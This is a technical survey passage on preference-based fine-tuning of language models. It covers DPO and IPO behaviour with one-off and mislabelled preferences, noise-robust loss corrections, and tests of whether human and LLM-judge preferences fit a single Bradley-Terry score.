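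The method reweights whole comparisons and not just prompts, so it also gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs, which tend to have a high loss. It can only change how much weight existing prompts get, so it can't add legal questions to a training set that has none. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the theoretical guarantees concern the convergence of the loss. They don't settle whether the method works on new prompts.

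Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, instead perturb the numerical representation of each prompt during training, and also protect against changes in user groups and preferences. They simulated prompt shift by replacing words with synonyms. For a model with half a billion parameters, this shift reduced DPO's accuracy at ranking pairs from 86.9% to 83.2%, while their method reached 85.5%. For a model with one billion parameters, DPO lost only about one point, which left little room for improvement. Replacing words with synonyms is also a much milder test than changing the subject or language.

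*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robustness should target the labels instead, because iterative DPO keeps renewing the prompts and responses. This is true of the responses, but the prompts change only if someone collects new ones. The on-policy procedure above draws prompts from the same pool in every round.

There is still little evidence on larger shifts. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) notes that earlier work usually examined one training objective at a time. A team can run its own test with little effort by leaving one category of prompts, such as coding or medical questions, out of training and comparing the policy with the reference on that category. If the policy improves much less there than on held-out prompts from the other categories, collecting prompts from actual users is likely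 to help more than a robust loss.

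## Handling one-off and mistaken labels

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every observed preference rate is 100% or 0%. This causes problems for DPO even if every rater reports an honest preference, and mistaken labels cause more.

### Why β stops restraining the policy

On a single comparison, the DPO loss −log σ(m) is 0.69 at a margin m of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It keeps falling as the margin widens but never reaches zero.

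Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if raters always prefer A to B, the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero at every value of β. Bradley-Terry requires an infinite gap between the two rewards in this case, and a finite KL penalty can't outweigh it.

Ordinary preferences can look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time.

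In a real run, β still has some influence because training stops after a finite number of steps. A margin of 5 requires the log ratio of the two responses to change by 50 at β = 0.1, but only by 5 at β = 1, so how far the policy moves depends on both β and the length of training. A network also shares its parameters across prompts, so unless it memorises individual labels, it has to average over similar pairs and gets closer to the true rates. Overfitting should therefore be worst with large models, small datasets and many passes over the data.

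Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Stopping training early helps, but the final policy then depends on when someone chose to stop.

### IPO: regressing onto a finite target

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. They start from a general objective:

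E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here y comes from the policy, y′ from whichever model wrote the dataset's responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts a probability to log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the first term equals the expected reward minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they increase about as much when a probability rises from 99% to 99.6% as when it rises from 50% to 73%.

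IPO leaves the probability as it is. The reward for a response becomes its average win rate g(y) against the dataset's responses, which can't exceed 1. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with g in place of r. Taking the ratio of its probabilities for two responses removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

h(y, y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / β

where h is the log of π(y|x)/π(y′|x) minus the same quantity for the reference model. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is optimal, so one could train it by minimising the squared difference between the two sides.

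The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues show that individual labels can replace them. Let I be 1 if the rater chose y and 0 otherwise. If y and y′ are independent draws from the same model, replacing g(y) − g(y′) with I changes the expected squared error only by a constant. This works because h is a term for y minus a term for y′, so averaging over opponents turns the labels for each response into its win rate. Each comparison also counts in both orders, once with a target of 1/β and once with a target of 0. Combining the two squares gives the IPO loss:

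E[ ( h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β) )² ]

The DPO margin is βh, so the IPO target is a margin of ½ at any β. If a pair's margin exceeds ½, further training lowers it.

When the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and raters always prefer the first, DPO's optimum gives the first response all the probability at every β. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 5, so β still controls how far the optimum is from the reference. Their β values are not comparable, because IPO's win rate and DPO's Bradley-Terry reward are on different scales.

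### What IPO gives up

With one label per pair, IPO has the same target whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that this target is a fixed change from the reference model, which may be too small to correct the reference's ranking. At β = 0.1, the target is an increase of 5 in the log of the probability ratio between the better and worse responses. If the reference gives the worse response more than e⁵ (about 148) times the probability of the better one, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the worse response higher.

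IPO's optimum also depends on where the pairs came from, even with full support and a realisable reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO's reward as the average probability of beating a response from the reference model, so changing the opponents changes the reward. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and people prefer A to B 60% of the time. Against opponents as good as B, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%. Against opponents so good that B wins only 1.8% of the time, A wins 2.7%, so the gap that IPO trains towards is less than a tenth as large.

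Nor does IPO repair poor coverage, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

Their experiments are small. The main one trained a table of three probabilities on three comparisons that ranked the responses A, B, C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how much the problem matters in a language model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) later compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B in *RE-PO*. IPO had the higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, 43.6% against 40.8%, but DPO had the higher raw win rate, 42.9% against 41.6%.

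Another repair gives each pair its own finite target. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) first trains a reward model, then uses regression to train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. This method can distinguish a slight improvement from a large one and needs no reinforcement learning, but it brings back the reward model, along with any errors that model has learned from noisy labels.

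### What random mistakes do to a preference rate

A rater may misread a prompt, click the wrong button or lose concentration. The simplest model of these mistakes gives every label the same probability ε, the *flip rate*, of being the reverse of what the rater intended. If the true preference rate is p, the observed rate is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 90% and ε = 20%, this is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

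As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, flips don't change which response has the majority, but they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a true rate of 60% becomes 56%, and its log-odds fall by about 40%. A true rate of 99% becomes about 79%, and its log-odds fall by about 70%. Because the shrinkage is uneven, no single change to β can undo it in DPO. It can also make data that follow Bradley-Terry look inconsistent with that model.

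Mislabelled pairs also receive a large share of the gradient weight in DPO. Suppose the policy has reached a margin of 2 in the right direction on every pair, but one label in five is reversed. Each reversed pair then has a gradient weight of 0.88, against 0.12 for each of the others, so the reversed pairs supply 65% of the total weight. Further training either reduces the margins or makes the network memorise the mistakes.

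### How often do raters disagree?

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%, whether people or language models did the labelling. Such figures often mix mistakes with real differences of opinion.

In the original DPO paper's human evaluation, two raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's, and 87% of the time when comparing PPO's summaries with much worse ones that PPO wrote at a high sampling temperature. If each pair has one right answer and each rater independently flips the label with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so the implied flip rates are 23% and 7%. It seems unlikely that the raters were three times as careless in the first task, and the summaries there were probably closer in quality.

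Error-free raters would also agree 65% of the time if, in every pair, 77% of people preferred the same response. To separate mistakes from differences of opinion, a team can show some raters the same pairs again after a few weeks. A rater who reverses a choice has either made a mistake or has no stable preference. If two raters disagree but each repeats their original choice, they disagree for some other reason. Liu and colleagues also treat noise and differences among annotators as separate data quality problems. Differences among annotators need a different remedy from the ones below.

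### Two corrections for a known flip rate

The first correction is *label smoothing*, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

For a single label, this loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which is a margin of 2.20 when ε is 0.1. The gradient weight is DPO's weight minus ε, so it falls to zero at that margin and changes sign beyond it. Label smoothing therefore also stops the margin from growing without limit.

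However, smoothing doesn't recover the true preference rate. With many labels per pair, it effectively applies the noise a second time. In the example above, an observed rate of 74% leads the policy to predict 64%, which is even further from the true 90%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

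To see why this works, let L be the DPO loss with the correct label and L′ the loss with the reversed one. A correct label arrives with probability 1 − ε and contributes (1 − ε)L − εL′, while a reversed label arrives with probability ε and contributes (1 − ε)L′ − εL. In the average, the L′ terms cancel and L remains with a factor of (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. After the division, the expected loss is exactly the loss on clean labels. With many labels, the minimum is where

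σ(m) = (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

and for the example this is 0.54/0.6, or 90%.

On a single label, the unbiased loss behaves worse than DPO's. Its gradient weight is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so when ε is 0.2 the weight never falls below one third, and the loss goes to minus infinity as the margin grows. The correction relies on averaging over many labels, either for the same pair or for similar pairs that share parameters, so it would not protect a network that memorises individual labels.

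The table gives the preference rate that each method predicts when the true rate is 90%, the true flip rate is 20% and labels are plentiful.

| Assumed flip rate | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.30 | 60% | No finite margin |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves the unbiased correction incomplete, but still better than none. Overestimating it is more dangerous. In this example, 26% of labels favour the less popular response. If the assumed flip rate reaches that share, the formula implies a preference of at least 100% and the margin again grows without limit. Overestimating does less harm with smoothing, because the predictions only move towards 50%.

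Both methods work less well as the flip rate ε nears one half. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for the unbiased method that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A 20% flip rate requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, a 40% rate 25 times as many, and a 45% rate 100 times as many. At 50%, the labels contain no information. The proof assumes a known flip rate, fixed features and good coverage of those features.

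### A controlled test with 40% of labels reversed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrections by having GPT-2-large continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled pairs of continuations, and they kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. They then reversed each label with probability 0.4 and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the mean classifier score, out of 1, after 1,000 steps.

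| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The formulas help explain why smoothing did poorly. When 40% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 100% becomes a noisy rate of 60%, and smoothing at ε = 0.4 reduces it to 52%, which leaves almost nothing to learn. For IPO, a uniform flip rate of ε has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. A 40% flip rate therefore makes β effectively five times as large, so a smaller β might have helped. IPO limits the damage from any one label but does not correct for flips.

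Wrong labels also lowered the mean reward of RLHF with PPO, from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.78, a larger drop than DPO's. In this experiment at least, having a separate reward model did not prevent the drop.

The test suits the unbiased correction, since the flips were independent and the experimenters had set their rate. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where nobody knows the rate, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, the unbiased correction improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%. Cao and colleagues did not find this advantage on newer models. On Llama-3-8B, the unbiased correction scored 37.3% on length-corrected AlpacaEval, below DPO's 40.8% and label smoothing's 41.3%. The mathematics of the correction is right, but its benefit on ordinary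 datasets is doubtful.

### Errors that raters share

The flip model assumes that a mistake is equally likely in either direction, but many real errors favour one direction. For example, raters in a hurry may take length as a sign of effort and choose the longer answer. If this habit added 1 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, raters would choose it 73% of the time when both answers were equally good.

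An unbiased correction at ε = 0.2 turns this 73% into 89%, because it treats the observed rate as a weakened version of a stronger preference. Smoothing turns the 73% into 64%, which reduces the bias but also weakens every true preference. Neither these nor any other symmetric correction can bring the rate back to 50%, because the labels alone are not enough to identify which part of the preference comes from length.

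Adding raters who share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, only makes the estimate of the biased rate more precise. Held-out accuracy doesn't expose the bias either, because models that have learned it score higher on test labels that share it. If labels are instead flipped at random at a rate below 50%, the test set still ranks models correctly, because a model that is more accurate on clean labels is also more accurate on noisy ones.

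Detecting a shared error requires judgements from people or procedures that don't share it. To check for a length bias, a team could ask careful raters to relabel a few hundred pairs and compare how often each set of labels favours the longer response. If the rates differ, the team can collect pairs of similar length or add a length term to the loss.

### Estimating which labels to trust

A single flip rate treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, gives each rater a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater is correct, and estimates it during training. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for problems with hidden variables, in which the hidden variable here is whether each label is correct. For each batch:

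1. Use the current policy to compute the probability s = σ(m) of the recorded preference.
2. Combine s with the rater's reliability to get a confidence that the label is correct: w = sη / ( sη + (1 − s)(1 − η) ).
3. Train on the label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w.
4. Move the rater's estimated reliability towards the average confidence in that rater's labels.

Suppose η is 80% and the policy's margin on a recorded label is −2, so s is 12%. The confidence w is then 35%, and the net gradient weight, w − s, is 0.23, compared with 0.88 under DPO. At a margin of −5, the net weight falls to 0.02. Under Cao and colleagues' formulas, w exceeds s for any reliability above 50%, so training still pushes the policy towards the recorded label, however weakly. This is milder than their description, in which training reverses direction on a label that is probably wrong.

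This makes RE-PO far less sensitive than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy's preferences, which helps if the policy is right. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only when the model already predicts the true preference rates. Without that assumption, a rater whose labels split 74% to 26% could be perfectly reliable on close pairs or 80% reliable on clear ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat the wrong labels as reliable. A rater with unusual but sincere values may also look unreliable, and so may a careful rater among many who favour longer responses.

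The estimates were tested by training a model with half a billion parameters on copies of a dataset with randomly flipped labels. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, both with one simulated rater and with two. The flips were the kind of random error that the method assumes.

They then trained two larger models on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. These datasets don't identify raters, so they used one reliability value for all labels. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

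| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 43.6 |
| IPO with RE-PO | 32.9 | 48.3 |

The seven-point gain for DPO on Mistral depends heavily on the settings. It was obtained with an initial reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1, and changing either setting gave scores between 30.1 and 33.4, or 1.6 to 4.9 points above DPO. Cao and colleagues report these variations on the same benchmark as their main results. If they also chose the settings using that benchmark, the seven-point gain is probably too high.

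MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people, is a better test of the idea because each rater can have a separate reliability. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's score from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama-3 and from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral. Down-weighting some labels seems useful, but the higher scores do not establish that those labels were mistakes. They might have been honest judgements on close pairs.

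### Treating several faults at once

DPO-COV combines three changes to the DPO loss (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*).

To handle corrupted labels, the method gives each pair its own noise term, which can account for a surprising label but carries a penalty of λ per unit. Substituting the exact formula for the best noise term shows that the change amounts to capping each pair's gradient weight at λ. At λ = 0.7, the cap affects only pairs with margins below −0.85. At λ = 0.1, it affects every pair with a margin below 2.2, so all pairs count equally at first.

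DPO-COV adds a small reward for keeping the preferred responses probable, to limit overoptimisation (the drift towards responses that the data barely cover). To limit verbosity, it adds ω times the difference in length to the margin inside the loss. If the preferred response is longer, length then accounts for part of the preference, and the policy learns less from the pair. This addresses a shared error directly, but at the chosen ω of 0.0005, a difference of 200 tokens adds only 0.1 to the log-odds.

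Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√N with N comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. The result assumes a realisable, bounded reward, adequate coverage, and noise terms whose total size grows no faster than log N. If labels are flipped at a constant rate, the total noise grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking. The guarantee therefore covers a large dataset with a few corrupted labels, but not one in which a fifth of the labels are wrong.

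A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 7,000 pairs, and the experiment was then repeated with 25% of the labels reversed. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Preview.

| Method | Original labels | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 6.50% |
| Noise term only | 7.04% | 6.80% |
| Length term only | 7.30% | 6.38% |
| Overoptimisation term only | 5.50% | 5.92% |
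| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% |

On the corrupted data, the noise term did better alone than with the other two terms. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so one percentage point is about eight answers, and most of these differences could be chance. Average answer length was nearly the same, at 700 for DPO-COV and 709 for DPO.

Reversing a quarter of the labels lowered DPO's score by only 0.26 points, whereas *ROPO* cites a finding that 10% more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Even with the original labels, DPO had improved little on the starting model here, so there was little improvement for the reversed labels to remove. An experiment in which DPO improves a lot with clean labels would measure much better how much these corrections help.

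## Testing whether the preferences fit a single score

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference rates for A over B and for B over C determine the rate for A over C. Real preferences can break this rule even when every label is correct, so it is worth testing for this before training.

### The log-odds must add up

Write f(A, B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B, which under Bradley-Terry is r(A) − r(B). The score of B cancels when we add two comparisons:

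f(A, B) + f(B, C) = f(A, C)

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85. If each response had a single score, the log-odds of A beating C would be the sum of the other two, about 1.69, which corresponds to a rate of 84% rather than 70%. No set of scores fits these rates exactly, even though they rank the three responses consistently.

A split of opinion among raters can produce these numbers. Suppose A is the shortest answer and C the longest, and 70% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers while 30% always prefer the longer. Every comparison then splits 70 to 30. Bradley-Terry predicts more agreement when two answers are further apart in score, but here the split stays the same however much the lengths differ.

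Most preference datasets can't show whether preferences fit a single score, because they compare only two responses per prompt. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that n responses have n(n−1)/2 separate preference rates, while the model has only n−1 free scores. With two responses, there is one rate and one score gap, so the model always fits. With three, there are three rates and only two free gaps, so it can fail. The test therefore needs at least three responses to the same prompt, however many labels each pair has.

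### A cycle among consistent people

Preferences can also lack any overall ranking, even if every rater has one. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each individual's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

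If three people each rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divides larger sets of responses into separate groups of three to show that the chance of at least one cycle grows with the number of responses, reaching at least about 44% for 30 responses. Real raters agree far more than people ranking at random would, so this calculation shows that cycles are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are.

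### Curl and strong stochastic transitivity

Wills and colleagues measure departures from Bradley-Terry by adding the log-odds around three responses:

curl = f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

Since f(C, A) is −f(A, C), the curl is zero whenever the log-odds add up. *Triangle-curl* is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over sets of three independent responses from the same source. Its size is easier to interpret after dividing by three, which gives the mean squared error in the log-odds that remains after fitting the best possible scores.

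*Strong stochastic transitivity* is a weaker condition. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues explain that a broad family of single-score models satisfies this condition, including Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so any model in which a larger gap means a higher preference rate satisfies the condition.

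Curl detects any failure of Bradley-Terry, including a wrong choice of curve. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is more serious, because it rules out a single score with any increasing curve. The table compares the two tests on five sets of true preference rates.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Curl | Strong stochastic transitivity | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | 0 | Holds | Bradley-Terry preferences |
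| 64% | 64% | 73% | 0.15 | Holds | The same preferences with 20% of labels flipped |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | Holds | Two groups with opposite rankings |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 1.29 | Fails | No single score, though a ranking exists |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 | Fails | Three groups whose rankings form a cycle |

### Which test to use on noisy labels

A positive curl is hard to interpret because random labelling errors can produce one even when the underlying preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In the second row of the table, the true log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, so the first two add up to the third. If raters flip 20% of labels at random, the log-odds become about 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. The first two now add up to 1.14, so the curl is about 0.15.

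Uniform flips can neither create nor remove a violation of strong stochastic transitivity as long as the flip rate is below one half, because they keep all the preference rates in the same order and leave 50% at 50%.

On noisy data, it therefore makes sense to test strong stochastic transitivity first. If it clearly fails, a uniform flip rate can't explain the failure. If it holds but the curl is positive, the next step is to estimate the flip rate from repeated labels, correct the preference rates for it, and see whether the curl disappears. It would disappear in the flipped example, but no flip rate removes it in the 70% example, because the correction raises all three rates equally and makes the curl larger.

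This protection applies only when flips are equally likely on every pair. Suppose A and C are both long and technical, and raters comparing them flip 45% of their labels. The true preference rate for this pair, 88%, then falls to 54%. That is below the 64% for the other two pairs, so the data violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the intended preferences fit a single score.

Sampling error can also make the condition appear to fail when it holds. If all three true rates are 70%, the condition holds exactly, but the rate for A over C will be the largest of the three in only about a third of samples, so the other two thirds will appear to violate it. A test has to compare the number of observed violations with the number expected from chance alone.

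### When the way pairs are built guarantees a fit

Some datasets follow Bradley-Terry because of how someone assembled them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider pairs in which a "good" source writes the preferred response and a "bad" source independently writes the rejected one. Let p⁺(y) and p⁻(y) be the probabilities that each source writes y in answer to a given prompt. If a pair contains y₁ and y₂, the odds that y₁ is the preferred one are

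[ p⁺(y₁) · p⁻(y₂) ] / [ p⁺(y₂) · p⁻(y₁) ]

This is the ratio of p⁺/p⁻ for the first response to p⁺/p⁻ for the second. The log-odds are therefore a difference of scores, and the score of a response is

r(y) = log( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )

A team that takes preferred responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model automatically gets data that fit Bradley-Terry. But the score measures only how much more likely the strong model is to produce a response than the weak one. If the strong model opens with "Certainly" ten times as often, that opening adds about 2.3 (the natural log of 10) to the score, other things being equal, whether or not anyone likes it. Swapping the two sources would reverse the sign of every score, and the data would still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. The team therefore has to check separately that the preferred source is better in the ways that matter.

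If the reference model generated the rejected responses and β is 1, the RLHF formula multiplies p⁻ by p⁺/p⁻, so the optimal policy is p⁺. DPO therefore trains the model to imitate the source of the preferred responses.

Preferences can follow Bradley-Terry even when the good and bad responses are dependent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that editing a bad response to produce the good one breaks the independence condition, and suggest that Bradley-Terry may then be the wrong model. Their theorem shows that for any Bradley-Terry preferences, some dataset of independent good and bad responses has the same preference rates, but the actual dataset need not be independent. For example, when raters choose between two samples from one model, the chosen and rejected responses are usually dependent even if the raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Pukdee and colleagues also acknowledge that independence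 is hard to test in high-dimensional data such as text. Comparing preference rates on sets of three responses is a more direct check.

### Seven language models and four tasks

Language models now label many preference datasets, so it matters whether their choices fit a single score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on driverless cars). Every model compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the prompt and the items in both orders.

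For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the preference rate for the top item over the bottom one fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then worked out how large the average shortfall would be if the choices came from a single score plus noise:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others.
2. Fit the preference rate for each pair as a non-decreasing function of the gap between the two averages, passing through 50% when the gap is zero.
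3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted rates, with the same number of comparisons as the real one.
4. Count how often the simulated shortfall is as large as the real one.

Testing against this null model rejected a single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt wording and presentation order, and the shortfall was still larger than the null model predicts, so differences in wording or order don't explain the excess.

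In the separate tests, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With enough comparisons, a test can detect departures too small to matter in training.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, in which each choice comes from one of several orderings. The mixture's noise term replaces some choices with coin tosses, which has the same effect as a uniform flip rate. They summarised the mixture by an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share it equally. An asterisk marks estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge well.

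| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

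The people's votes split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, gives priority to law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Since the votes came from many different people, they seem to reflect real groups with conflicting rankings.

Several orderings can reflect confusion rather than several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, which has one correct order, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call such cases structured confusion. Estimates near five orderings are also less trustworthy, because the statistical model allows at most five and was worse at recovering five in simulated data.

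Gemma 4 31B fits a single ordering on three tasks, yet it also fails the statistical test for one on all three. Its departures from a single ordering are probably real but small. The null model may also contribute to the failures, because Chawla and colleagues justify using average win rates in place of scores by assuming that the scores are close together. That assumption is doubtful for a model that makes nearly the same choice every time.

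The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is good evidence that the extra orderings capture real structure in the choices. However, jokes and isotopes are not alternative answers to a user's prompt, so we can't infer from these results how much curl an ordinary preference dataset contains.

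### Evidence from people

People often fail to repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare chatbot answers in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This was 74% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Participants could answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

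If someone picks the same response from a pair 80% of the time, two of their independent answers about that pair will agree 68% of the time. If they prefer A to B and B to C at that 80% rate, then under Bradley-Terry they prefer A to C 94% of the time. With only one label for each pair, the three labels form a cycle 7.5% of the time, even though the person's preferences fit a single score exactly. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

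The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Three labels can form a cycle in two ways, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or with all three reversed. Under Bradley-Terry with independent labels, the two directions are equally likely. The curl is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If repeated labels on the same three responses keep producing a cycle in the same direction, random mistakes are a poor explanation.

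*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found sets of three models that violate strong stochastic transitivity in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. One set, ChatGLM-6B and two other early open models, also violates the weaker rule that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The observed win rates alone don't show that these violations exceed sampling error. Arena users also write their own prompts, so a cycle could arise because different pairs of models faced different prompts. Such a cycle is therefore weaker evidence against a single score than a cycle among three answers to one prompt.

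Some dataset builders treat cycles as defects to clean up. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for inconsistent groups of labels, then corrects or down-weights those that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes preferences as often intransitive but keeps Bradley-Terry as an approximation. This kind of cleaning can remove genuine disagreement along with mistakes. It also makes the remaining data fit a single score better, so a team should test the raw labels before cleaning them.

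### Evidence from automatic judges

How often an automatic judge's preferences form cycles depends on the judge and on how similar the responses are. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older judges on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of prompts, with the highest rate when all three competing models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, close to the rate that coin tosses would produce. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, no cycles between models remained.

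Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, asking about each pair three times. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and half of the documents had at least one. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that low averages hide widespread inconsistency. For some judges, though, the difference is mostly due to the number of triples per document. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if each had an independent 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, 36% of documents would contain at least one. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with the 0.8% rate, had cycles in 33% of documents. For Mistral Small, with a rate of 4.1%, the same calculation predicts 90%, but only 50% of documents had cycles. Its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents, and in the worst of them 30% of triples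 formed cycles.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no cycles when six small, recent models judged school texts. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, which turns many potential cycles into ties. Most of the transitivity violations they did find had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C". This pattern is compatible with a single score. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, and a judge might detect only the larger difference.

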